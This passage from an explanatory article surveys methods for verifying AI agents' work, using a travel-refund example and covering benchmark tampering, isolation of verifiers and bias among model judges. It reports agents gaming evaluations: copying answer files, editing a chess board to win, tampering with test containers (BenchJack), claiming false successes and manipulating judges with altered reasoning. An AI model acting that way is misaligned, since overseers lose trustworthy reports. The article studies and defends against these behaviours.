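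Another role writes the **obligations**, the conditions that must hold for a claim to be true. It derives the obligations for the final outcome from the task, without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't lower the standard. The graph therefore doesn't decide the final verdict, and an agent can pass with a bad argument for a correct result.

A critic then looks for situations where every condition holds but the claim is false, such as a $120 refund to somebody else's card, or where the claim is true but a condition fails, such as two refunds of $95 and $25. If it finds either, the obligations go back for repair. If an objection still stands after the last round (the fourth, in the experiments), the claim stays unverified.

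For each remaining obligation, one role proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the result settles the question. The third can order the check to run again. Fixed rules then assign one of five verdicts, from best to worst:

- "verified", if conclusive evidence shows that every obligation holds;
- "supported", if every obligation holds but some of the evidence is limited;
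- "partial", if some obligation can't be checked and the others hold;
- "unverified", if a check fails to complete, or if all the evidence comes from the record;
- "refuted", if conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory obligation does not hold.

### Thirty of 36 tasks, with ties

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether these verdicts help choose the best of several attempts at a task. They used the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks on which LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores had clustered, with five attempts at each. Agent-as-a-Verifier earned credit on 30 of the 36, compared with 24 for LLM-as-a-Verifier on the same model and about 28 for the best published version of that method.

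Their scoring favours their own system. They count a task as solved if a successful attempt is *among* the top-ranked ones, and they don't break ties. If a successful and a failed attempt tie for first as "verified", the task earns full credit, although a developer who had to pick one would be right only half the time. A tie among all five attempts would always earn credit, since each of the 36 tasks has at least one successful attempt. LLM-as-a-Verifier gains almost nothing from this, because Kwok and colleagues designed its scores to avoid ties and its tournament returns a single attempt.

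Sun, Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 credits involved a tie, so the tie-breaking rule's contribution is unknown. If they had picked at random among tied attempts, four two-way ties between a success and a failure would have lost them two tasks on average, erasing the lead over the best published version. Erasing the lead over the same-model version would take twelve such ties. The paper also describes the tie-breaker inconsistently. The main definition counts violated advisory conditions, while an appendix uses the share of obligations that the verifier confirmed, which would leave fewer ties.

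Even without ties, 36 tasks is a small test. If the two systems on the same model were equally good and differed on eight tasks, a split of seven to one or wider would happen by chance about 7% of the time. *Verify by Doing* reports such choices better, because its selector records whether it chose an attempt based on the evidence, found a tie, left the question unresolved or used a fallback.

Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six tasks. In two, it accepted a failed attempt based on evidence that the agent being checked had produced. In another two, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, in one case because the check needed an image-segmentation model that would not run in the verifier's restricted environment.

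### The eigenvalue task

In one case, Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected an attempt that the benchmark had wrongly rewarded. The task was to write a fast function that takes a matrix $A$ of size up to 10 × 10 and returns its dominant eigenvalue $\lambda$ with an eigenvector $v$. By definition, $Av = \lambda v$, and the task required the two sides to match within a small tolerance.

To gain speed, the agent added a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. For

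$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

it returned the eigenvector $(b,\ \lambda - a)$ whenever $b$ was not zero. That is correct algebra, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke the shortcut:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -5.4\times10^{23} & -5.4\times10^{23} \\ -0.53 & 0.93 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\lambda$ and $a$ differ by less than 1, but the computer can't distinguish numbers of this size unless they differ by tens of millions, so it calculates $\lambda - a$ as exactly 0. After scaling, the function returns $(-1, 0)$. The second entry of $Av$ is then 0.53, while the second entry of $\lambda v$ is 0. The reference routine handles the same matrix correctly, so the requirement could be met.

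The benchmark missed the fault because its two correctness tests reset the random number generator to the same starting point, so both used the same single matrix of each size. The speed test used 100 more matrices per size but did not check the answers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking. That seems too strong a term for the code itself, which has an ordinary numerical bug and does nothing to manipulate the tests. The agent's conduct is more questionable, because it delivered the shortcut even though its own stress test had failed on a 2 × 2 matrix. Either way, the verifier produced a counterexample that anyone can run, which is much stronger evidence than a low score from a judge.

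The same literal reading of instructions can also lead the verifier to the wrong verdict. In another task, the instructions named three code libraries, and the verifier refuted a successful attempt because the code also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python. A stronger model in the verifier's roles made the same mistake.

### Using the verifier while the agent works

Agent-as-a-Verifier can also check claims during a run and return any counterexample to the agent. With this feedback, the same agent solved 11 of the 12 public FrontierMath problems (up from 8), 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks (up from 63), and 45 of 50 tasks from the security benchmark CyberGym (up from 37). On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about $e^{-34.6}$, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted that answer analytically, and the agent corrected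 it.

Part of the gain may come from extra work. On the first two benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue, up to three times, while the unassisted agent could stop at any time. On CyberGym, both agents had the same two-hour limit and nothing forced them to continue, so the improvement there is better evidence that the feedback itself helped. Each agent tried each task only once.

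### Cost and waiting time

An investigation takes many more model calls than a single judgment. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) and 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated script. On recorded OSReward attempts, it used at least 345,000 tokens, about ten times as many as three ordinary judges combined. Sun and colleagues recommend VeriCUA for filtering data and setting rewards rather than for interactive use. The travel company's customer might be willing to wait a minute and a half to hear about her refund, but a longer delay would be hard to justify.

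Agent-as-a-Verifier is even slower. Producing a Terminal-Bench attempt took about 3 minutes and cost 2 cents, but checking it took tens of minutes. A developer could generate many more attempts in that time, though they would only help if something could pick out the good ones. Still, a fair comparison would give LLM-as-a-Verifier the same budget, and Sun, Chen and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

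Sauron shows that active checking can be cheaper than other ways of reading the same material. Giving Sauron the whole record at once tripled its cost and raised its F1 by 0.01. But the savings disappear when the verifier has to rule out errors anywhere in a record. On TRAIL, Sauron cost about $5.70 per record, roughly twice as much as either alternative.

The choice of model matters more than any of this. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Sauron's cost per personal-assistant run fell from $2.98 to 8 cents, and its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.91. That is nearly as good as Gandalf on the expensive model, at about a fiftieth of Gandalf's cost. A verifier can also save money by learning when to stop inspecting. The one trained by Wang, Lu and colleagues used 48% to 60% fewer inspection tokens than GPT-5.4 with worked examples.

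### Requirements missing from the list

A verifier can investigate every listed requirement perfectly and still accept a failure if the list is incomplete. Sauron's results don't measure this risk, since people wrote its criteria. VeriCUA and Agent-as-a-Verifier have to write their own. VeriCUA drafts more than one rubric and merges them, and its instructions forbid requirements that the user's request does not imply. This prevents invented criteria, but a rubric for "cancel B-417" might then contain nothing about B-418.

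Agent-as-a-Verifier's critic looks for missing conditions, but it is also a model and can make mistakes. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth, but it saved the wrong one. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the verifier used the agent's own ranking as evidence and returned "verified". With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, it returned "partial", which Sun, Chen and colleagues count as a correction.

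The correction looks lucky. Terra's obligations required the saved file to match the ranking in the agent's record, which it did, but didn't require the saved document to be the fifth most similar. The verdict was "partial" only because a different item was missing from the record. If that item had been present, the wrong answer would apparently have passed.

### Inspection that changes the state

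Opening an unread email marks it as read, so a verifier that clicks on the email to check its contents may destroy the only sign of whether the agent had opened it. A careless click in a booking system could do more damage.

VeriCUA limits this risk by choosing from a fixed list of read-only operations and rejecting inputs that could hide a command. It also compares the stored data it targets before and after the reads, which would reveal changes to that data but not to anything else. It reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. On AndroidWorld, it works on a saved copy of the phone that takes about 15 seconds to restore, so every check can start from the same state.

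The verifier from Wang, Lu and colleagues operates the live interface instead. Its instructions forbid it to complete or repair the agent's task, but its actions still alter the environment, and each round of inspection starts from the state the previous round left. For training, the researchers record the official outcome before the inspection begins and allow only one verification attempt per final state.

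Rerunning an agent's actions does not reliably recover the original state, because the result may differ. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested only attempts whose outcome stayed the same in six repetitions, so their tests leave out unstable cases. Sun, Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the final states for their selection test by replaying recorded commands, and a check of a rebuilt state can be wrong about the original. The travel company cannot repeat or replay a live payment, so it should give its verifier read-only access to the ledger.

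### When "not verified" counts as failure

Sauron can't abstain, so it marks an unresolved criterion as unmet and notes that the evidence was missing. This default hardly affected its results, since only 2 of its 65 disagreements with people came from running out of budget. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave an unresolved verdict the lowest reward in training, below a wrong verdict, which encourages their verifier to guess.

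Published figures for OSWorld and ScienceBoard imply that agents succeeded at least as often on attempts where VeriCUA abstained as they did overall, so an abstention is not a sign that the agent failed.

Another kind of evidence can settle some of these cases. On a set of AndroidWorld attempts, repeating the same code-based checks brought modest gains, but adding one pass that could look at screenshots raised both the share of cases decided and the agreement with the official checker to 87%. For B-417, if the ledger check doesn't settle whether the refund went out, the verifier should try a different source or pass the case to a clerk, and the company should not have the agent repeat the refund.

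## Keeping the verifier's environment and inputs separate from the agent

A verifier that opens the payment ledger itself can find a refund that the agent's screenshots never showed. Its verdict is still unreliable if the agent can edit the ledger, or if a confident note from the agent changes how the verifier's model reads the entry. **Isolation** limits this kind of influence. It covers four flows between the agent, the verifier and the environment:

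- what the agent can change in the verifier or its evidence;
- what the agent can read of the checks and the expected answers;
- what the agent can say to the verifier;
- what the verifier can change in the environment.

Each flow needs its own decision, because some restrictions cost a verifier almost nothing and others take away evidence it needs.

### What the agent can change

A verdict depends on the verifier's code and the evidence the code reads. If an agent can alter either one, it can pass without doing the task, and the verdict will look the same as a legitimate one. The code and the evidence should therefore both be out of the agent's reach.

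That conclusion is too strong for B-417, because cancelling the booking means changing a row that the verifier will later read. The agent has to be able to change some of the evidence, and the company can only control how. It can let the agent request a refund through the payment tool but not write to the ledger, so that a refund entry appears only when the payment system has accepted a refund. Shi and colleagues cite a case without such a barrier, in which an agent told to win against a chess engine edited the board until the engine resigned, so the final state showed a win that the agent had not earned by playing.

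Several popular benchmarks left their checks open to tampering by the agents they were scoring. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring well without doing the tasks. BenchJack has to run each benchmark through its official entry point and can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator ran its tests in a container that the submitted code could modify, then accepted the results the container reported. Zhang and colleagues, who cite this audit, report that SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench had the same fault, and that scores of 100% were possible on all three.

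The audit shows what score an agent could get, not how leading models got theirs. But if an agent can score 100% without doing any work, someone has to check what it did, as well as its score, to know whether it solved the tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues found 219 flaws and sorted them into eight classes. Four classes concern what the agent can change or run, for example because it shares an environment with the evaluator or has more permissions than the task needs. One covers answers that the agent can read, and another covers text that manipulates a model judge. Even perfect isolation would not fix the other two, weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. For example, a check that accepts any message containing "120" would also accept "I could not refund the $120".

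Benchmark designers can repair many of these flaws. Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks without fatal design faults. BenchJack found no exploitable tasks in WebArena and OSWorld after at most three rounds, though a different attacker might still find some.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since the 1970s. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a **reference monitor**, which checks every attempt by a program to use protected data. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

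For the travel company, tamper-proof means the agent can't edit the ledger or the verifier's code and settings. The second requirement means the verifier checks every message announcing a refund before it reaches a customer, including messages the agent sends after a retry. The third means somebody can read the code that issues the verdict and work out what it will do.

A short rule-based check can meet all three. A model judge can't meet the third, because nobody can predict how a large model will respond to every possible record. Agent-as-a-Verifier, by Sun, Chen and colleagues, is a compromise in which only fixed code can award a pass, so people can examine the part that issues the verdict. Its models exchange structured objects instead of sharing a conversation, and a crash or malformed reply never counts in the agent's favour. The models still decide what to check, so if they overlook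 the refund, the fixed code will work as designed but award a pass based on an incomplete list of checks.

A verifier acts after the agent has finished, whereas a reference monitor, like the guards described at the start, acts before a program gets access. The verifier's evidence therefore needs protection throughout the run. Sun, Chen and colleagues give each logged tool call and its result a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The verifier later recomputes the digest, and a mismatch means the entry has changed. This works only if the agent can't replace the digests too, and a matching digest doesn't show that the payment system's reply was true.

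Write protection can be too strict. *Permission Denied* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents under security restrictions, points out that a strict enough policy makes some tasks impossible. Before interpreting any agent's result, the researchers replay the benchmark's reference solution under the strictest policy. If that solution no longer passes, they try to write another that obeys the policy. The travel company could similarly run a known-good cancellation on a copy of its system with the new permissions. If the refund call fails there, the permissions are at fault rather than the agent.

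### What the agent can read

Scale AI asked an agent to write two financial risk reports. According to Shi and colleagues, the agent skipped the analysis, opened the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word. The output looked perfect and passed.

A correct report is evidence that the agent did the analysis only if it had no easier way to produce the report, such as reading the answers from a file. This is a strong reason to hide the answers in benchmarks and training, which aim to measure what the agent can do or reward it for doing it. Hiding them matters less for a live booking, because the customer would still get the right refund for B-417 if the agent copied the correct amount, $120, from a colleague's note.

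In live use, the greater risk is that the agent can read the checks. An agent that knows the verifier looks only for an identity-check row can create that row without asking the identity questions. Hiding the check makes this less likely, but it is better to have the verifier read the conversation too.

Answers can leak from places other than an obvious answer file. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' commit histories. Removing those answers would lower the score to about 61%, although the model might have solved some of the problems without copying.

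Shi and colleagues recommend treating a weak rubric and a cheating agent as separate problems. One of their tasks scored the same figures in a spreadsheet, a report and slides, and an agent could earn most of the reward by reproducing the reference values. They fixed this by recomputing the results from the agent's submitted work and using the reference only as a secondary check. That fix might not have caught the copied risk reports, because their contents were correct. The designers have to move the answer file out of the agent's reach to prevent such copying, and they need the record, which shows the agent opening the file, to detect it afterwards.

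Making the answers unavailable to an agent is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to look at them. Zhang and colleagues use coding agents to write their verifiers, and the software that runs those agents never loads the scoring code, so the agents can't see the correct labels. When Sun, Chen and colleagues tested their verifier, they likewise gave it no access to the benchmark's own checker.

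Designers should tell the agent the requirements but hide the answers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has its auditors treat any gap between the instructions and what the tests demand as a fault in the task, since the agent cannot see the tests. The `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified had this fault. Dong and colleagues say more generally that a checker should test exactly what the task states. For B-417, the agent should know that it must confirm the customer's identity before cancelling, but it doesn't need to know which database row the verifier will query.

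Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide, because the same connection can expose answers and supply information the task requires. Dong and colleagues consider a blanket ban inappropriate when the task involves looking things up. They recommend a list of permitted sites for closed environments, and dating each task and logging the sources the agent retrieves for tasks on the live web. If the refund for B-417 depends on an airline's current fare rules, the company could permit the airline's site and keep a copy of the page the agent read.

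### What the agent can say to the verifier

The case for limiting the agent's words rests on three premises:

1. An agent can describe a success that never happened.
2. A model judge may change its verdict because of that description, even if the agent's actions and their results stay the same.
3. Writing a favourable description is easier than completing a difficult task.

If all three premises hold, an agent can cause false acceptances through its wording alone. The first premise is clear from the false reports described earlier, and the third hardly needs an experiment. Khalifa and colleagues tested the second in *Gaming the Judge* (2026). They altered the agents' stated reasoning in 800 records of web tasks, left every action and screenshot unchanged, and showed the original and altered versions to nine model judges.

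The most effective alteration raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 27 percentage points, from about 29% to about 56%. At those rates, a judge checking 900 failed cancellations would wrongly accept roughly 510 instead of 260. Some judges were much less affected. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, one type of alteration raised the rate by 7 or 8 points. These are older models, and the researchers altered the reasoning on purpose, so the results show how much wording can affect a judge's verdict but don't measure how often agents mislead judges in practice. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase.

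Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. GPT-4o's increase fell from 27 points to 18, and the increases for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 7.5 points to 3. The strongest countermeasures also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that these countermeasures mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at distinguishing real progress from invented progress.

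### Withholding the agent's account

Several verifiers restrict what the agent can influence instead of relying on a warning. The Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues writes its rubric without seeing the agent's attempt, and Agent-as-a-Verifier writes its conditions for success the same way. The agent therefore can't replace the goal with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. If the travel company's agent writes "cancellation complete, no refund needed", the verifier still checks for the refund.

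These designs protect the standard, but a verifier still has to judge whether the agent met it. Sanayei and colleagues give Sauron's claim checker only the claim and the cited passage, to keep the investigator's reasoning from influencing it. The agent can still mislead the checker if the cited passage is the agent's own statement, "I have refunded you," so a claim about a refund has to cite the ledger entry.

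The passage can also be too short. Suppose the agent claims that the customer agreed to the cancellation, but the citation contains only her reply, "Yes, go ahead." The checker can't tell whether she was agreeing to cancel the booking or to hear about other flights. The citation needs to include the agent's question, even though the agent wrote it.

When Khalifa and colleagues withheld all of the agent's unaltered reasoning from the judges, recall fell by as much as 13 points, probably because a click is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

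It also doesn't guarantee a good judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. It scored them by the chance that a judge rates a random true success above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge did not see the agent's closing message and scored only 0.64. Giving it the full task specification changed the score to 0.632. Judges also failed on AppWorld, where the agents write no closing message. They tended to treat long, complex sequences of calls as evidence of completion, whether or not any call had changed the state. An agent that looked up B-417 many times without refunding it could be judged successful without making a false statement.

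### Notes from people and other models

Text from sources other than the agent can also sway a verifier. For example, a company might screen attempts with a cheap model and pass its opinion to a more careful one. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested how an earlier opinion affects judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks.

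In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the attempt anyway because of the note. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before overriding it. The exact shares are uncertain because a panel of models assigned the causes, but a verifier with access to the state can clearly still be misled by what it reads.

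The note had about half as much effect in the agent's messages as in the judge's instructions. Verifier designers should therefore never copy the agent's text into the judge's instructions and should instead keep it in the record, labeled with who wrote it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a one-line instruction to distrust earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue against hiding earlier opinions altogether. They want a judge to accept an opinion only when the judge's own investigation confirms it.

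Their experiment probably understates the value of a real expert's opinion. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge had been wrong. If the judge was right 80% of the time, the "expert" was right only 20% of the time, which is far less reliable than a reviewer a company would employ. The travel company could use a better reviewer's opinion without letting it influence the verifier. The verifier would record its verdict on B-417 first, and the software would then compare that verdict with the reviewer's opinion and send any disagreement to a clerk.

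### What the verifier can change

A verdict should describe the state the agent left, but inspecting that state can change it. For example, a verifier that opens an unread email may mark it as read. The verifier therefore needs tools that can't write to the original.

Sun, Chen and colleagues run their checks on a captured copy of the final state. The verifier can run programs there and try unusual inputs without affecting anything the user relies on. For example, it could try to cancel booking B-417 a second time to see whether the system treats it as already cancelled. The same test might trigger another refund if it were run on the live system.

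Restricting the verifier's tools also limits the damage if text in the record manipulates its model. A manipulated verifier with read-only access can return a wrong verdict, but one that can also issue refunds might send money to the wrong person.

A copy can't show whether the money arrived later, so the verifier still needs read-only access to the live ledger. If the verifier finds the refund missing, it should report that and leave the repair to the agent or a clerk. If it made the repair itself, the final state would look correct, and nobody could tell from it that the agent had failed.

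### Where isolation costs information

A fully isolated verifier would receive only the customer's request and the final state. The agent would find it very hard to influence this verifier, but the verifier couldn't do much of its job.

A verifier given only the final state couldn't check most process requirements, such as the customer's consent for B-417. Sanayei and colleagues note that many of the actions involved leave no trace in that state. The verifier would also miss the copied answer file, since only the record showed that the agent had opened it. It couldn't judge whether the agent's closing message was true without reading it.

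Its list of requirements would also be worse. A rubric written from the task alone can contain invented criteria, and Rosset and colleagues argue that it can't anticipate every side effect, such as the cancellation of B-418.

Other missing context causes different failures. Veritas's customer-service checks were less accurate without its library of domain rules. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the description of the evidence a check would receive, most of the loss came from checks that produced no verdict. The number of software-repair attempts left without a verdict rose from 15 to 46, while agreement on the attempts that did get one fell only slightly, from 0.807 to 0.779.

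A verifier can still have the company's refund policy, a list of the available tables and a description of its own tools without seeing anything the agent wrote. Designers who want to keep the agent from influencing the requirements have no reason to withhold this context.

Write protection, hidden answers and a read-only verifier therefore have only minor drawbacks. They take engineering work, and a badly chosen permission can break a task, but replaying a known-good solution will usually reveal that. They don't remove evidence the verifier needs, whereas withholding the record, the agent's reasoning or the company's policies does.

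The best compromise is to control when the verifier sees the agent's own words. The travel company's verifier should write the requirements for B-417 from the request and the refund policy before it sees the attempt. It can then read the conversation to check identity and consent, and use the agent's closing message as a list of claims to test against the ledger and the bookings table.

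## Whether the verifier should be a different model from the agent

Isolation stops the agent from tampering with the verifier, but the two can still make the same mistake. Suppose the travel company's refund policy has a badly worded exception, and the agent misreads it and refunds $120 when the customer was owed $95. A verifier that runs on the same model may misread the exception in the same way. The usual advice is to make the verifier "independent", a word that covers at least four arrangements:

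- With a **fresh context**, the verifier starts a new conversation and doesn't continue from the agent's own reasoning.
- With a **different procedure**, the verifier does something the agent did not do, such as querying the ledger, instead of repeating the agent's steps.
- With a **different model family**, the verifier runs on a model that was trained separately, usually by another developer.
- With a **different organisation**, somebody other than the agent's developer or operator runs the verifier and decides what counts as success.

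A verifier can use a different model family from the agent's without being run by a different organisation, and vice versa. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge Microsoft's own Fara-7B, so the model family was different but the organisation was the same. An outside auditor who rented the agent's own model would have less reason than the agent's developer to publish flattering results, but the auditor's model would interpret a refund policy just as the agent did.

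### What correlated errors do to a second verifier

The argument for using a different model is that a model tends to make the same mistakes as a judge that it made as an agent, while another model makes different mistakes and so catches more of the agent's. The strength of this argument depends on the type of mistake. If the agent misunderstood the policy, a copy of it probably will too. But a copy that has to look up the ledger entry should find that the entry is missing when the payment call timed out and the agent wrote "refunded" anyway.

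The benefit of a second verifier depends on how often both are wrong together. Suppose both must accept an attempt, and each accepts a share $f$ of failed attempts. For a given failed attempt, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the respective verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. Each has mean $f$ and variance $f(1-f)$, so if $c$ is their correlation, the chance that both accept is

$$P(A = B = 1) = f^2 + c\,f(1-f)$$

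If each member of the pair accepts 10% of failures on its own ($f = 0.10$), the two together accept 1% when their errors are unrelated ($c = 0$), 5.5% when $c = 0.5$, and 10% when they always make the same errors ($c = 1$). Of the travel company's 900 failed cancellations, the pair would accept 9, about 50, or 90, respectively.

Requiring both verifiers to accept also lowers recall, but by less when their errors are correlated. If each verifier accepts 90% of true successes, the pair accepts 81% when their errors are uncorrelated and 85.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

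Two verifiers can have correlated errors even if they are unrelated models, because the same cases can be hard for both. Suppose one failed cancellation in ten is hard to spot, and each verifier wrongly accepts 70% of those but only 3.3% of the rest. Each then accepts 10% of failed cancellations overall. If their verdicts are independent within each group, both accept the same failed cancellation about 5% of the time, which is a correlation of about 0.44. Replacing one verifier with another company's model would not help if the same cases are hard for that model. A ledger query might help, because the ledger can settle cases that are hard to judge from the conversation.

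In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. They had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Engineers had proposed running several such programs side by side on the assumption that they would rarely fail together. Model judges seem to have a similar problem, since a vote among the best judges in the OSReward tests barely improved on the best one alone.

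### Measuring whether a model favours its own failures

When the verifier checks an agent directly, the parallel measure compares its false acceptance rate on its own model's failures with its rate on other models' failures. A higher rate on its own model's failures doesn't by itself show bias, because those failures may be harder to spot. Suppose verifier A accepts 20% of model A's failures and 10% of model B's. If verifier B also accepts 20% of A's and 10% of B's, then A's failures are just harder to spot. Such differences between agents can be large, as with the web judge that accepted GPT-5's failures twice as often as Fara-7B's.

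Testing both verifiers on both sets of failures solves this. If $f_{AB}$ is the share of B's failures that verifier A accepts, the own-model effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_{AA} - f_{BA}) + (f_{BB} - f_{AB})\right]$$

Each bracket compares two verifiers on the same failures. If one verifier is more lenient in general, averaging the brackets cancels that out. In the example, the effect is zero.

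*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for questions about medical images. Six open models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. The analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each model's errors were accepted. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own. A verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would then accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

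The effect therefore persisted even with a fresh context or with the answer hidden. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Solving again was also a worse way to verify answers than asking the model to judge them. Models accepted about 90% of wrong answers when they solved again, compared with 73% when they judged the answers.

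Changing the procedure helped more, even with the same model. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model solves the question again, and the difference between its two answers becomes a narrow question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a final call decides which answer the observation supports. False acceptance fell from 73% to 40%. The published averages imply that recall also fell, from about 84% to 62%, so some of the improvement came from accepting fewer answers overall, whether right or wrong. The gap between recall and false acceptance still doubled, from 11 to 22 percentage points. The verifier was still poor, but the models were small and the images were hard.

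### Self-preference and similar models

Research on this question began with short texts. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that language models could recognise their own summaries and scored them higher than other models' summaries. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), this preference grew in line with a model's ability to recognise its own text. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved, so switching to another developer's model may bring less independence than it used to.

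A judge can also score its own family highly because that family's work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that studies have to adjust for quality before calling such a preference a bias. Results differ between tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Qwen-based image models favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings, while *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of judges going easier on their own families.

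Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared the alternatives on problems with known answers, from Sudoku to mathematics and factual questions. They tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers, and grouped the results by whether a model was checking itself, a relative, or a model from another family. Their main measure is how much a verifier improves on the solver's accuracy:

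$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from models in other families. Among 12 of the models, verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

Some of this pattern may have causes other than shared errors. Precision can't exceed 100%, so a verifier checking a solver that is right 80% of the time can add at most 20 points. A strong model therefore has less room to improve on its own answers than on those of weaker families. The strong model's remaining errors may also be on harder problems, where any verifier would struggle. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also checked their work while solving, in 96% and 73% of outputs respectively, which left fewer easy mistakes for another check to find. The own-model effect in the medical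 study is better evidence of shared errors, because its analysis allowed for differences between the models' mistakes.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues also found that the results depended on the task. Verifying a Sudoku takes much less work than solving one, but checking a factual answer takes nearly the same knowledge as giving it. Checking whether a $120 refund is in the ledger is more like verifying a Sudoku, while checking whether the policy allowed the refund is more like checking a factual answer, so a different model is more likely to help with the policy check.

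### Tests on agents' records

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in judges that read records of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 agents doing customer service and data science. The judges were Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B was run at both low and high reasoning effort. The judges read one step at a time and flagged errors. No judge flagged its own family's steps significantly less often than the other family's.

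Flag rates mix a judge's leniency with the number of errors the agent made, but three experts also reviewed the flags. In the customer-service runs, they confirmed that there was an error at this many of the flagged steps:

| Judge | GPT-OSS-20B's runs | Qwen3's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 195 | 119 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 130 | 115 |
| Qwen3 | 105 | 77 |

If Qwen3 were lenient toward its own runs, it should fall further behind the GPT judge on those runs than on the GPT agent's. The comparison with the high-effort GPT judge showed the opposite, as Qwen3 found 65% as many errors in its own runs and 54% as many in the GPT agent's. Compared with the low-effort GPT judge, it found 67% as many in its own runs and 81% as many in the GPT agent's, which fits leniency. These inconsistent differences are weak evidence either way. The study also can't detect a blind spot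 that all the judges share, because the experts reviewed only runs in which at least one judge had flagged an error.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reported a different result on simulated customer complaints. Each of the four judges favored agents from its own model family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 and much smaller for GPT-5. The judges scored dialogue quality, so the results don't show how often a judge would accept a complaint as resolved when it wasn't.

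### When the outsider is a worse judge

Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems also tended to be more accurate verifiers. A travel company that replaces a strong verifier with a weaker one from another model family could therefore miss more of its agent's failures. Suppose the agent's own model accepts 15% of the agent's failures but would accept only 8% of another agent's. Despite that bias, it still catches more of the agent's failures than an outside model that accepts 25% of them. The company should compare the candidates' error rates on its own agent's attempts.

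A weak outsider is more useful as a second verifier. Suppose the company already has one that accepts 10% of failures and 90% of successes. Of 900 failures and 100 successes, it could expect:

| Second verifier, which must also accept | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A copy with the same error rates and a correlation of 0.5 | 50 | 86 |
| An unrelated outsider that accepts 30% of failures and 70% of successes | 27 | 63 |

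The verifier that uses a different model accepts 23 fewer false refund messages but holds back 23 more correct ones. It is the better choice only if sending a false message does more harm than holding back a correct one. Even then, the company should compare it with a stricter version of the first verifier.

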